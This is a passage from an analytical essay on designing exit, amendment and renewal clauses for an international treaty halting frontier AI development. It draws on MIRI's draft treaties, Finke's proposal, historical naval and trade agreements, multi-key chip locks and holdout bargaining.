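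Better drafting would close some of these gaps. The agreement could require a party that retracts its notice to restart the full notice period if it changes its mind again. It could also bar a party from leaving while inspectors are investigating it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule that keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends. But careful wording does not stop a party from ignoring the clause. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but in 2023 Russia announced that it was "suspending" its participation instead.

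### When leaving brings no advantage

The value of a notice period depends on what the other parties can do in that time. Suppose A gives N months' notice and is ready to resume development the day the notice ends. B needs R months from receiving notice to reach the position it would have held without the halt, because it has to decide to resume, move staff, obtain chips and perhaps build data centres. If R is no greater than N, both can resume on the same day; otherwise, A gets a head start of R − N months. For example, if A gives four months' notice and B needs ten, A's head start is six months.

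In the payoff table for the two parties, A gets 3 if both halt, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. If B can restore parity within the notice period, leaving gets A only 1, so A does better to stay. If B cannot, suppose A's head start gives it a probability w of winning before B catches up. Leaving is then worth 4w + (1 − w), or 1 + 3w, which is more than 3 when w exceeds two thirds. A halt can therefore survive a right to leave if the notice is long enough for B to respond and A believes B will.

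Such an exit doesn't upset the balance between the parties, but it is still harmful. If A leaves anyway, perhaps because it no longer believes a race is dangerous, all the parties start racing again.

B must also be legally free to respond. When one state leaves a multilateral treaty, the others normally remain bound to each other. If leaving requires four months' notice and B takes a month to react to A's notice before giving its own, B is bound for a month longer than A, however fast it can build. The treaty can prevent this by letting one party's notice release all parties on the same date.

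The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it for all parties by giving two years' notice. The treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

No country could legally start building before the others, but the treaty did not limit design work. Japanese engineers used the notice period to work on the Yamato class of battleships, which were nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. Japan laid down the first in November 1937 and kept its size secret. The other navies had two years' warning that Japan would build, but they didn't know what kind of ships to expect. An AI developer serving out its notice could likewise work on training methods, which are easier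 to hide than a shipyard. The notice period therefore needs at least as much inspection as the halt itself.

A long wait can also outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The first American withdrawal took effect in November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The next administration soon rejoined, though the United States gave notice again four years after the first exit. Koremenos and Nau found longer waiting periods, during which members cannot give notice, in treaties meant to hold governments to their own earlier promises. They found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to cheat each other. A halt would have both problems, but three years is a long time to forbid exit in a field that changes as fast as AI.

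### Four months or twelve

For an agreement that caps training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is twelve months, but the fastest actual construction of a leading AI data centre took around four. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outside state could start training.

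Four months is therefore the maximum, since a party that had to give longer notice might still be bound when the newcomer was ready. But notice must also be long enough to keep one party from getting ahead of the others. If the other parties had no suitable data centres and needed twelve months to build them, four months' notice would leave them eight months behind a party that had prepared in advance. No notice period can meet both requirements if newcomers build quickly and the parties build slowly.

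The conflict is milder if the parties keep large data centres for running existing models, which Finke's cap would allow, because they could then switch chips to training without building anything. But in Gan's model of a pause, a larger stock of chips also makes a secret restart faster.

Finke compares the proposal's four-month notice period with those in 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau. It falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements required at least as much notice, and the most common periods are six and twelve months. Agreements with a stronger temptation to cheat tend to require longer notice, so one would expect a halt to be near the top of the range. Finke keeps the period short because a state outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no such state had a realistic chance of doing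 so. Better control over chip sales to outside states would therefore weaken the case for any right to leave.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, takes a much harder line on withdrawal. Its draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article XV lets a party withdraw for extraordinary events, by its own decision, on twelve months' notice. During those months it must do the following:

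- cooperate with the agreement's officials until they can certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves;
- remove its AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory to an approved place, or make them permanently inoperable.

The duty covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The former party is still subject to what the draft calls protective actions. If credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence, other states may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the facilities.

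On paper, the right to withdraw is no longer a right to race. A state that followed the procedure would leave the organisation but still be subject to the main limit. It would be less able to develop AI than when it was a member, and the others would still claim the right to stop it by force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties.

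The remaining parties could perhaps impose such terms on a small state. The terms seem hard to apply to the United States or China, the only initial members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement by consensus. If the United States gave notice, it would have to move its chips to a place approved by the council it shared with China, while China kept its own chips. The United States could also block that approval while it remained a member. An American government that wanted to race would do better to ignore Article XV, and the other parties would then have to consider sanctions or an attack against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and cite North Korea, which continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

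The paper mentions tougher devices that the draft agreement leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or AI chips could need continuing approval from several parties to run. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them from a departing state. With any of these devices, even a great power could lose a lot by leaving. But each government would have to trust that nobody would use the device in an unrelated dispute.

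### Clauses that let a party match a rival

A party that fears a newcomer may not need to leave the agreement if a matching clause lets it loosen its own limits in response to what a rival does, while the rest of the agreement stays in force. The best-known matching clauses are the "escalator" clauses of the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936.

The 1930 treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 allowed any of the three limited powers to exceed its limit in a class of ship if it judged that new construction by a state outside the limits had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

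The 1936 treaty, which Japan refused to join, had a more automatic trigger. It limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan had not, so the limit rose. The next year Japan would not say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and the United States, Britain and France used another clause to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. These clauses let the three parties respond to Japan while keeping limits among themselves, but they did not slow Japan down.

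A matching clause between parties, which lets each race only after the other has, is much safer than a free right to resume. Neither party can lawfully get the payoff of 4 that comes from racing alone, but one that is afraid of falling behind is still protected because it may race if the other does.

The weak point of letting a party leave or loosen a halt on its own when a rival moves is that the party may be mistaken about the rival. Suppose a halt has five parties, each with an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has moved, and that one mistaken response sets off all the others. The chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and over three years it falls to about 46%. Such a halt would probably collapse by mistake within three years, even if nobody cheated. Requiring inspectors to confirm the rival's move first would reduce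 the errors, but a party whose rival really had moved would have to wait for confirmation before responding.

AI companies have put similar clauses into their safety frameworks, their published policies on the precautions they will take with dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

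Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a comparable exception. The company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place.

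A single company may be right that loosening its safeguards adds little risk, but this reasoning works badly when every company adopts it. Once one developer has done so, each of the others can claim that it adds little too, and the least careful developer sets the standard for all. The London treaty at least required a party to tell the others how large its increase would be, so they could respond in proportion. A company with a safety framework judges its rivals' conduct for itself and can rewrite the exception at any time. The frameworks are useful evidence of what developers would ask for in a halt agreement, but they give a rival little reason to hold back.

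### Why states want a way out

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A state that is unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and perhaps to accept stricter limits, if it knows it can leave. Once it has joined, a lawful exit gives it an alternative to breaking the rules. The other parties lose a member but get advance notice. Governments may change their minds about the risks of AI within months, so they have more reason than usual to want an exit clause. Finke expects that a party with no plausible way out would be more likely to violate the agreement.

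The effect may not be large. More than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had no exit clause, so states have often agreed on security without one. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* also contradicts the idea that exit leads to stricter limits. In its model of cooperation between countries whose domestic politics may change, the degree of cooperation affects how likely a country is to leave, and the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. For AI, this would favour a looser cap that fewer parties wanted to escape.

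Letting a party break its limits temporarily may be a good compromise. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner study governments that set trade barriers repeatedly and sometimes face unpredictable political pressure. They find that an agreement is easier to reach and lasts longer if a government under such pressure can break its limits for a while in return for a penalty fixed in advance.

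In practice, the penalties for using an escape clause can fall out of use. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer notes that members of the postwar trade agreement GATT invoked its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Over time, they almost stopped paying compensation or facing retaliation, which were supposed to be the penalties. The effects of escaping an AI agreement would also be harder to reverse. A government can remove a tariff and let trade recover, but a developer that escaped a cap for six months would keep the model it had trained and everything it had learned. To deter that, the penalty would have to match a permanent gain.

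An exit clause may also persuade few would-be cheats to leave openly instead. Helfer asks why a government would leave publicly if it could cheat in private with little risk of discovery. With most treaties, one reason is that a lawful exit brings fewer penalties and usually does less harm to the government's reputation. With a halt, however, giving notice also warns the rival, so a government that hopes to win by surprise has a strong reason to cheat. Open withdrawal will appeal mainly to governments that fear a newcomer or have stopped believing in the danger, and deterring the others depends on inspection and penalties.

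A right to leave can give a party leverage even if the party never leaves. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States used withdrawal, and the threat of it, to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to change, and it later rejoined both. A party that could gain by leaving a halt could use the same threat to get the others to formally agree to looser terms.

A country that is catching up may push hardest for an easy exit. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, treats the cost of leaving as one of the things states bargain over when they want an agreement with a rising power. A follower that expects to overtake the leader has good reason to avoid being locked into today's balance of power, while the leader has as much reason to worry about a clause that lets the follower leave as soon as it has caught up.

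Helfer's main objection to easy exit is that parties put less into making an agreement work when they expect their partners to leave. Under a halt, they would keep chips, research teams and training plans ready in case a rival gave notice of withdrawal. These preparations would let them respond faster, making withdrawal less attractive, but would also speed up a secret restart.

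## How a right to revise by common consent is written and enforced

A treaty can hardly stop all its parties from changing it together, though it can forbid any one of them to leave alone. Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 54(b) lets them end it by unanimous consent. Even if a clause forbade any amendment for thirty years, the states that wrote it could sign a new treaty deleting it. The clause may still help politically, because a government that wanted to delete it would have to break a thirty-year promise in public.

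The Convention does give the parties one way to limit their own power to revise. Under Articles 36 and 37, a treaty can give a right to a state outside it, and if the parties meant that right to be irrevocable, they cannot later remove it without that state's consent. For example, the parties to a halt could promise a neutral state that the cap on training compute would not rise without its approval. They would then need that state's consent to raise the cap, but together they could still change anything they all agreed on.

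If a treaty has more than two parties, Article 40 entitles all of them to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. Suppose A, B and C have capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and only A and B accept an amendment raising the cap to 10²⁵. A and B are still bound to C by the old cap, so if either does a run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, it breaches its obligation to C even though the amendment allows the run between A and B. By default, C can therefore hold A and B to the old cap just by not accepting the amendment.

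These rules apply only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. The drafters can therefore choose whose consent a change needs, what counts as consent, which terms are easier to change, and what happens if the parties do not agree.

### Whose consent an amendment needs

MIRI has published two draft agreements that make very different choices. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. Both forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models already in use in 2025 had exceeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train.

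Under *Article XIV* of the book draft, any party may propose an amendment to the main text. A third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must accept it before it takes effect. In the later draft, only the Executive Council can adopt an amendment, and its members, at first the United States and China, must all agree. The council must send its proposals to the other parties with an explanation. Those parties may recommend their own amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt.

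| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can propose an amendment** | Any party, if a third of the parties support considering it | The Executive Council; other parties may only recommend |
| **Who must accept it** | Every party | Every council member, at first the United States and China |
| **What silence means** | Acceptance after 90 days, if the council recommended the change | The draft has no such rule |
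| **Who can change the training limits** | The technical body, with a majority of a 15-member council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes the change |
| **How long an emergency change lasts without council approval** | 30 days | 30 days |

Scher and colleagues limit how many states must consent, so that the agreement can respond quickly. They also argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. This is convincing in the case of the United States and China, because neither could change the main text alone or be outvoted.

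Other countries would get a much weaker promise. By joining, India or Britain would accept in advance whatever the two council members later agreed, which reverses the default in Article 40. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council reaches consensus, while withdrawal takes twelve months, so a country that objected would be bound by the new terms for a year before it could leave. It could ask for a council seat, which would give it a veto, but the existing members decide whether to add one.

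### When silence counts as consent

The book's draft gives every party a veto over amendments to the main text, so a slow parliament or a change of government could hold up an amendment that nobody opposes. Suppose the treaty has 190 parties and each has a 99% chance of completing its acceptance on time. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, has never been amended. Its members adapt it through conferences every five years, where they try to agree on how to carry it out.

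To keep an inattentive government from blocking a change, the book's draft treats the change as approved if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. A determined government can still block it by sending a letter. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same rule, but only for administrative and technical changes. The book's draft applies it to the main text, so a government that missed the deadline could unintentionally agree to a weaker ban.

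Ninety days is also short for a country whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote on treaty changes. Its government might have to reject every proposal provisionally to protect parliament's right to decide. Some governments would then object to changes they had nothing against.

The two drafts also differ on what happens when a developer asks to train a model and gets no reply. Both require a report before any run larger than 10²² operations. In *If Anyone Builds It*, a run within the limits counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. In the later draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing before training starts. The later rule is safer because a lost message delays a training run instead of letting it begin.

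### Changes that do not need an amendment

In both drafts, the strict procedure covers the wording of the main articles, while the technical body can change specific definitions and methods more easily. This body employs the agreement's inspectors and experts, and its tests of new models are supposed to show whether the limits need revising. Some such division is necessary because it would be impractical to convene every government whenever someone invents a new training method.

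Both drafts treat the cap on training compute as a technical detail, which is a problem because raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations would allow training runs a thousand times larger without changing the wording of the ban on superintelligence. Both drafts require an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purposes. A party could argue to the Executive Council that a thousandfold increase is fundamental, but the council would then be judging a change that it had approved or declined to veto.

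The easier procedure for changing the cap badly weakens the book's draft. If the council cannot reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and needs ten present to hold a vote. Six votes could therefore be enough to raise the cap, even if the United States and China both voted against it. Exempting a single activity, such as medical AI, takes two thirds of the council, so it would be easier to raise the cap for everyone than to exempt medicine. This looks like a slip, and the drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions.

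Both drafts also give the Director-General, who heads the technical body, an emergency power to immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. If somebody published a method that made training ten times more efficient, the Director-General could cut the cap to 10²³ operations the same day, which would keep the most capable permitted model about as capable as before. Under the book's draft, a council majority could then keep the lower cap. Under the later draft, either the United States or China could block this, and the old cap would return while the new method remained available.

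The wording was presumably meant for tightening, but it also permits emergency loosening. A government might persuade the Director-General that the security risk lay in falling behind a developer outside the agreement. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and one a hundred times larger in 30 days. The trained model would still exist after the cap came back, so a mistaken loosening is harder to reverse than a mistaken tightening, which delays some research for a month.

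The later draft also leaves unclear whether a council member could stop such a change on the first day. It gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it also keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days. A drafter could remove the danger by allowing emergency changes only if they tighten the rules.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Under both MIRI drafts, the halt continues if the parties cannot agree on a change. Finke instead proposes an agreement that would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely use more computing power. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would need to agree on them. If they could not, they could agree to extend the halt for two more years or let it end.

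Finke borrows the idea of deferring the hardest decision from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on specific limits. AI develops too fast for an agreement to copy this exactly, so Finke's cap would apply from the first day and only the rules for relaxing it would come later. The parties would keep the final decision because some of them will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict.

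A fixed term has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether it has expired. But if the halt lapses unless every party renews it, any party can end it for all by refusing, even if the treaty contains no right to withdraw. If the halt instead continued by default, a party that refused to agree to a change would keep it in force.

In the payoff table, this veto is less tempting than a right to race alone. If A refuses to renew, B is also free to race, so both do, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it had under the halt. A would want that only if it had prepared a large head start or had stopped fearing a race.

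But A can also use the date to bargain. B would refuse terms that cut its score from 3 to 1.5 if the halt continued by default, but it may well sign them if refusing would leave it with 1. A doesn't have to threaten anything illegal, because the treaty will end the halt if A does nothing. B could refuse anyway, expecting A to back down because A would also be left with 1, but B would then risk losing the halt.

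Renewal also becomes harder as the number of parties grows. Finke assumes China and all NATO members would sign, which makes 33 states. If each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to an extension, the chance of unanimous renewal would be about 72%. At 95% each, it would be about 18%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase, although the rest would have to accept that group's decision.

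The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows another way to write an expiry date. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. They could not vote to end it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and no single government could have blocked the extension by withholding consent. New START ran for ten years and could be extended by up to five, but only if both the United States and Russia agreed. They used the extension, and the treaty has since expired.

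The drafters might instead let the halt relax automatically once set conditions are met, so that no government has to agree at the time. Finke shows how this can give somebody else a veto. If the halt can end only after the creation of a global AI project that includes a particular state, that state can prolong the halt by staying out. If the condition is a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wants the halt to continue can try to cause one. Companies that stand to profit from a looser cap will work hard to meet the letter of any condition.

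### The lapse of the WTO moratorium

For 28 years, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a commitment that expired unless its members renewed it by consensus. In 1998 they promised to continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. This moratorium came up for renewal at their ministerial conferences, which they hold about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes how it lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003. Both times, the renewal failed because the members couldn't agree on other matters, although they were not fighting over the moratorium itself. They restored it in 2001 and 2004.

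As digital trade grew, some developing countries came to believe the moratorium was costing them tariff revenue. Jose finds that because each extension needed consensus, countries regularly used the moratorium as leverage in wider negotiations. In 2022 a group including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block the extension and agreed to it only in the last days of the conference.

The wording also became stricter, as the texts collected in eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* show. In 2017 the members extended the moratorium until their next conference. The 2022 decision set a final expiry date but mentioned that ministers or the WTO's General Council could extend it. The 2024 decision set the moratorium to expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention a further extension.

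WTO members met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and failed to renew the moratorium on e-commerce tariffs. The United States had first asked for a permanent moratorium and then for one lasting until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted the longer extension and those two blocked it. But the Trade Representative also complains there that the WTO could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that the United States could have had a two-year extension and turned it down. The members agreed on no extension, even though both sides preferred some extension to none. The conference chair said that they "ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban*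 (2026).

In May Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension. The General Council still took no decision on the lapsed moratorium when it met again in early October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Jose reports that 23 members have meanwhile agreed not to charge each other the duties from 8 May, and that 67 are going ahead with a broader agreement on electronic commerce that includes a permanent ban. The 67 want the WTO to recognise their agreement, but this also requires consensus, and other members have blocked it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's Director-General for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's text and records who has joined. The European Union defended the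 decision.

The WTO moratorium was a milder commitment than a halt would be. Members could not enforce it through the dispute procedure, and Jose doubts that many will rush to impose duties that are hard to collect. After Seattle, they could renew it retrospectively. A gap in a halt would do more damage, because the parties could not undo any training done during the gap. If drafters want an expiry date, they could keep the halt in force for a fixed period after talks fail, so that running out of time at a conference would not start a race.

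### Chips that need several approvals

Under all these rules, a government can still ignore the required procedure and order its engineers to start training. Machine enforcement could make this harder by building the requirement for joint consent into the chips. The chips Aarne and Petrie describe would accept new rules only with other states' signatures, and would keep running under the old rules without them.

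The locks that Scher and colleagues mention are stricter, because the chips would stop working once the other parties stopped approving them. Finke describes a similar arrangement in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any state can halt development by withholding its key. Either method would restrict more than the halt does, because it would also stop hospitals and businesses from running permitted models on those chips.

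The number of approvals required affects both how often the chips stop by accident and who can change the rules. Suppose five states each hold a key, the chips need fresh approval every month, and each state independently has a 2% chance of failing to send it because of a fault or a dispute at home. If the chips need all five approvals, they will stop in about one month in ten. If any three are enough, they will stop about once in 13,000 months. But if the same three can also change the rules, they can loosen the limits against the wishes of the other two. A sensible design would let any three states keep the chips running under existing rules but require all five to change those rules.

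No state operates such a system. Finke assumes that the parties to a halt would have to manage without one. Scher and colleagues call for research on tamper-resistant chips to begin now, and would rely at first on inspectors with physical access to data centres.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

The software that runs on the chips could also carry out the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government's instructions unless following them would break a particular treaty. If an official asked such an agent to set up a training run above the cap, it would refuse. Rival governments are unlikely to let each other read every order they give their agents, because the orders would reveal too many secrets, but they might be able to verify how the agents were built.

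The agents' reliability then depends on who can change the text they follow. The article describes this text as stable, certified and jointly agreed. If A runs its agents on its own computers and can quietly replace the text, A effectively has a right of unilateral revision. To prevent this, the agents could accept a new version only if every member of the revising group had signed it, and inspectors would have to check that the agents were using the signed version. A could still give the forbidden work to ordinary agents or human engineers, so this method would not replace inspections of chips and data centres.

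The parties might also change what the text means without amending it. One option in the article is for agents to apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, which require an interpreter to take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. If the United States and China agreed, for example, that "training run" does not cover some new method, their agents would have to consider that agreement. The article's other option is a special body to settle questions of interpretation. Its rulings could loosen the halt without the consent of either government. A revision clause that requires joint consent for amendments should therefore require it for binding interpretations too.

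Treaty-following agents are still a proposal, but developers already use some of the techniques. AI companies train models to follow written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained on material that includes the laws of war. But a company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes, so they bind it no more firmly than the exceptions in its safety framework do.

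### Signatures and delays on a blockchain

Software already enforces joint consent on blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain under common rules. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and often controls money. Its designers can require several people to sign any change to the program, and can impose a waiting period before the change takes effect. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has used a two-day delay so that customers who dislike an approved change can withdraw their money first.

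A halt agreement could use the same combination for loosening limits. A delay of some weeks would give inspectors time to check the signatures and let a government that had signed by mistake withdraw its approval. In the later MIRI draft, amendments take effect without delay once the council agrees. The emergency power to tighten limits would have to remain exempt, because a delay would defeat that power's purpose.

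Thefts of cryptocurrency show how joint approval can fail. In 2022 attackers stole about $600 million from the Ronin network, which required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company held four keys and had access to a fifth through an old arrangement that nobody had cancelled, so attackers could get enough keys by breaking into that company. If several parties to a halt relied on one ally to store their keys, they would have the same weakness. In 2025 attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers, so that the staff gave away control of the account when they signed what looked like a routine payment.

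The people whose computers run a program can agree to change it even if the program has no procedure for doing so. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and diverted about $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's code had no way to reverse the theft, but most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the money. A minority refused and kept the original record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Similarly, the states that owned the chips under a halt could agree to replace a lock that nobody could open, though they might have to buy new hardware.

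## How one party can block a change the others need

If every party has to sign a revision, any of them can stop it by doing nothing. This helps prevent a reckless loosening of the halt, but it is a serious fault when new training methods have made the limits too weak, or safety research has made them needlessly strict, and one government will not sign the change.

### Sincere and strategic holdouts

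A sincere holdout refuses because it prefers the present terms. It may think the change is dangerous or expect to lose chips, money or influence. A strategic holdout would gain from the change but refuses in the hope that the others will offer it something in return for agreeing.

The least that a sincere holdout will accept depends on its own loss, while the most that a strategic holdout can demand depends on what the others stand to gain. Suppose a halt gives A and B 3 each, and a revision would give A 6 and B 2.5. B is a sincere holdout, and any payment above 0.5 would leave it better off signing. Now suppose the revision would give each of them 5. Both would gain 2 without any payment, so if B refuses to sign, it is a strategic holdout. A would rather hand over most of its gain than lose the revision, so B can demand almost 2, which would leave B with nearly 7 and A with little more than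 3.

The amount a holdout can demand grows with the number of parties. If 33 parties would gain 2 each, a single strategic holdout could ask the other 32 for up to 64. If every party tried this, their combined demands would far exceed the value of the revision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe the problem in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. When a decision needs unanimity, each voter has a monopoly on its own consent, which the others need, and can try to get the entire benefit of the agreement in return. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn voters to gain the most.

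The other parties can't easily tell whether a government is blocking a revision out of sincere concern or to get money, since one that wants money can always report that its scientists are worried. A sincere holdout may also be right. If it objects because it believes the revision could lead to human extinction, no payment will change its mind, and the others ought to listen.

A strategic holdout can strengthen its position by limiting its own ability to concede, for example with a law that forbids its diplomats to sign unless they win certain concessions. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models players who announce the least they will accept, where each announcement has some chance of binding them at the vote. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the possible gain. An efficient equilibrium exists only if the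 players are few enough and their announcements are likely enough to bind. The chance of being bound probably matters because players risk less by bluffing when they can usually back down.

### The odds of unanimity

Even without strategic holdouts, a large group will often fail to agree. Suppose the halt clearly needs tightening, and each member of the revising group independently has a 95% chance of backing the change. The chance that all n members back it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 90% for two members, 60% for ten and 18% for the 33 states in Finke's scenario. For 33 members to have a 90% chance of agreeing, each would need a 99.7% chance of backing the change.

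The members could vote again after a failure. If they voted once a year and each result were independent of the others, the chance of three failures in a row would be 54% with 33 members, 6% with ten and about 0.1% with two.

Assuming that governments decide independently makes agreement among allies look harder than it is. Governments read the same research, and allies tend to follow one another. If the 32 NATO members always voted alike, only their shared decision and China's would matter, and the chance of unanimity would go back up to 90%.

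Among rivals the calculation can err the other way, because American support for a change may itself make China suspicious of it. Repeated votes also help less than the calculation suggests, since a government that refused last year will probably refuse again if its reason hasn't changed. The 95% would also fall if members noticed that refusing might earn them a payment.

### How a fixed cap loosens by itself

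A fixed cap on training compute weakens as training methods improve, so a party that blocks a tightening lets the cap weaken, though it may say that it is only keeping to what everyone signed. For this reason, Finke warns that a compute cap will not pause AI development by itself, even if it is lower than what developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues think that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained at their own limit of 10²⁴ operations could be much more capable than those trained at it in 2025.

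Effective compute can be used to measure how much a fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. It is the number of operations a developer would have needed, using the methods of some starting year, to train an equally capable model. If better methods multiply effective compute by g each year, a cap of C operations allows C × gᵗ of effective compute after t years. If g is 3 and one party vetoes every cut to the cap for three years, a run at the cap has 3³, or 27, times the effective compute it had when the parties signed. To hold capability constant, the parties would have had to cut a cap of 10²⁴ operations to about 3.7 × 10²².

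The result depends heavily on g. If effective compute grew fivefold each year, it would grow 125-fold in three years. AI systems that help with AI research could increase the rate.

Restrictions on research would slow the growth in effective compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid research into better training algorithms as well as large training runs, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the restrictions cut growth to 20% a year, effective compute would increase only 1.7 times during a three-year veto. But inspecting what researchers are thinking about is harder than counting chips, and the list of forbidden research would itself need updating as the field changed.

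So a party that wants more capable AI can wait and refuse every tightening, rather than propose a loosening that the others would reject. In this respect, a veto over tightening is a slow version of a right to loosen alone, although the extra capability is lawful for every party and doesn't by itself give any of them a head start.

The drafters could take away this advantage by writing a falling cap into the original agreement. If the cap dropped by two thirds each year, it would offset a threefold annual gain in effective compute without anyone's further consent, and a party that wanted to stop the fall would have to persuade the rest. The schedule would sometimes be wrong. If methods improved only twofold each year, the permitted effective compute would fall to 30% of its starting level after three years, and a single holdout could keep it falling. People who fear AI more than delay would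 accept that risk, but governments counting on medical or economic benefits might not, and they would want to settle the schedule before signing.

### The cost of losing a vote and the cost of agreeing

Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They consider one member choosing the rule in advance, without knowing what proposals will come up. Requiring more members to agree makes it less likely that the others will adopt something harmful to that member, and requiring unanimity makes it impossible. But it also makes agreement take more time and bargaining, and causes more good proposals to fail. The best rule minimizes the combined losses from harmful decisions and from the difficulty of reaching agreement.

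The following figures, invented for illustration, show how this works in a group of ten.

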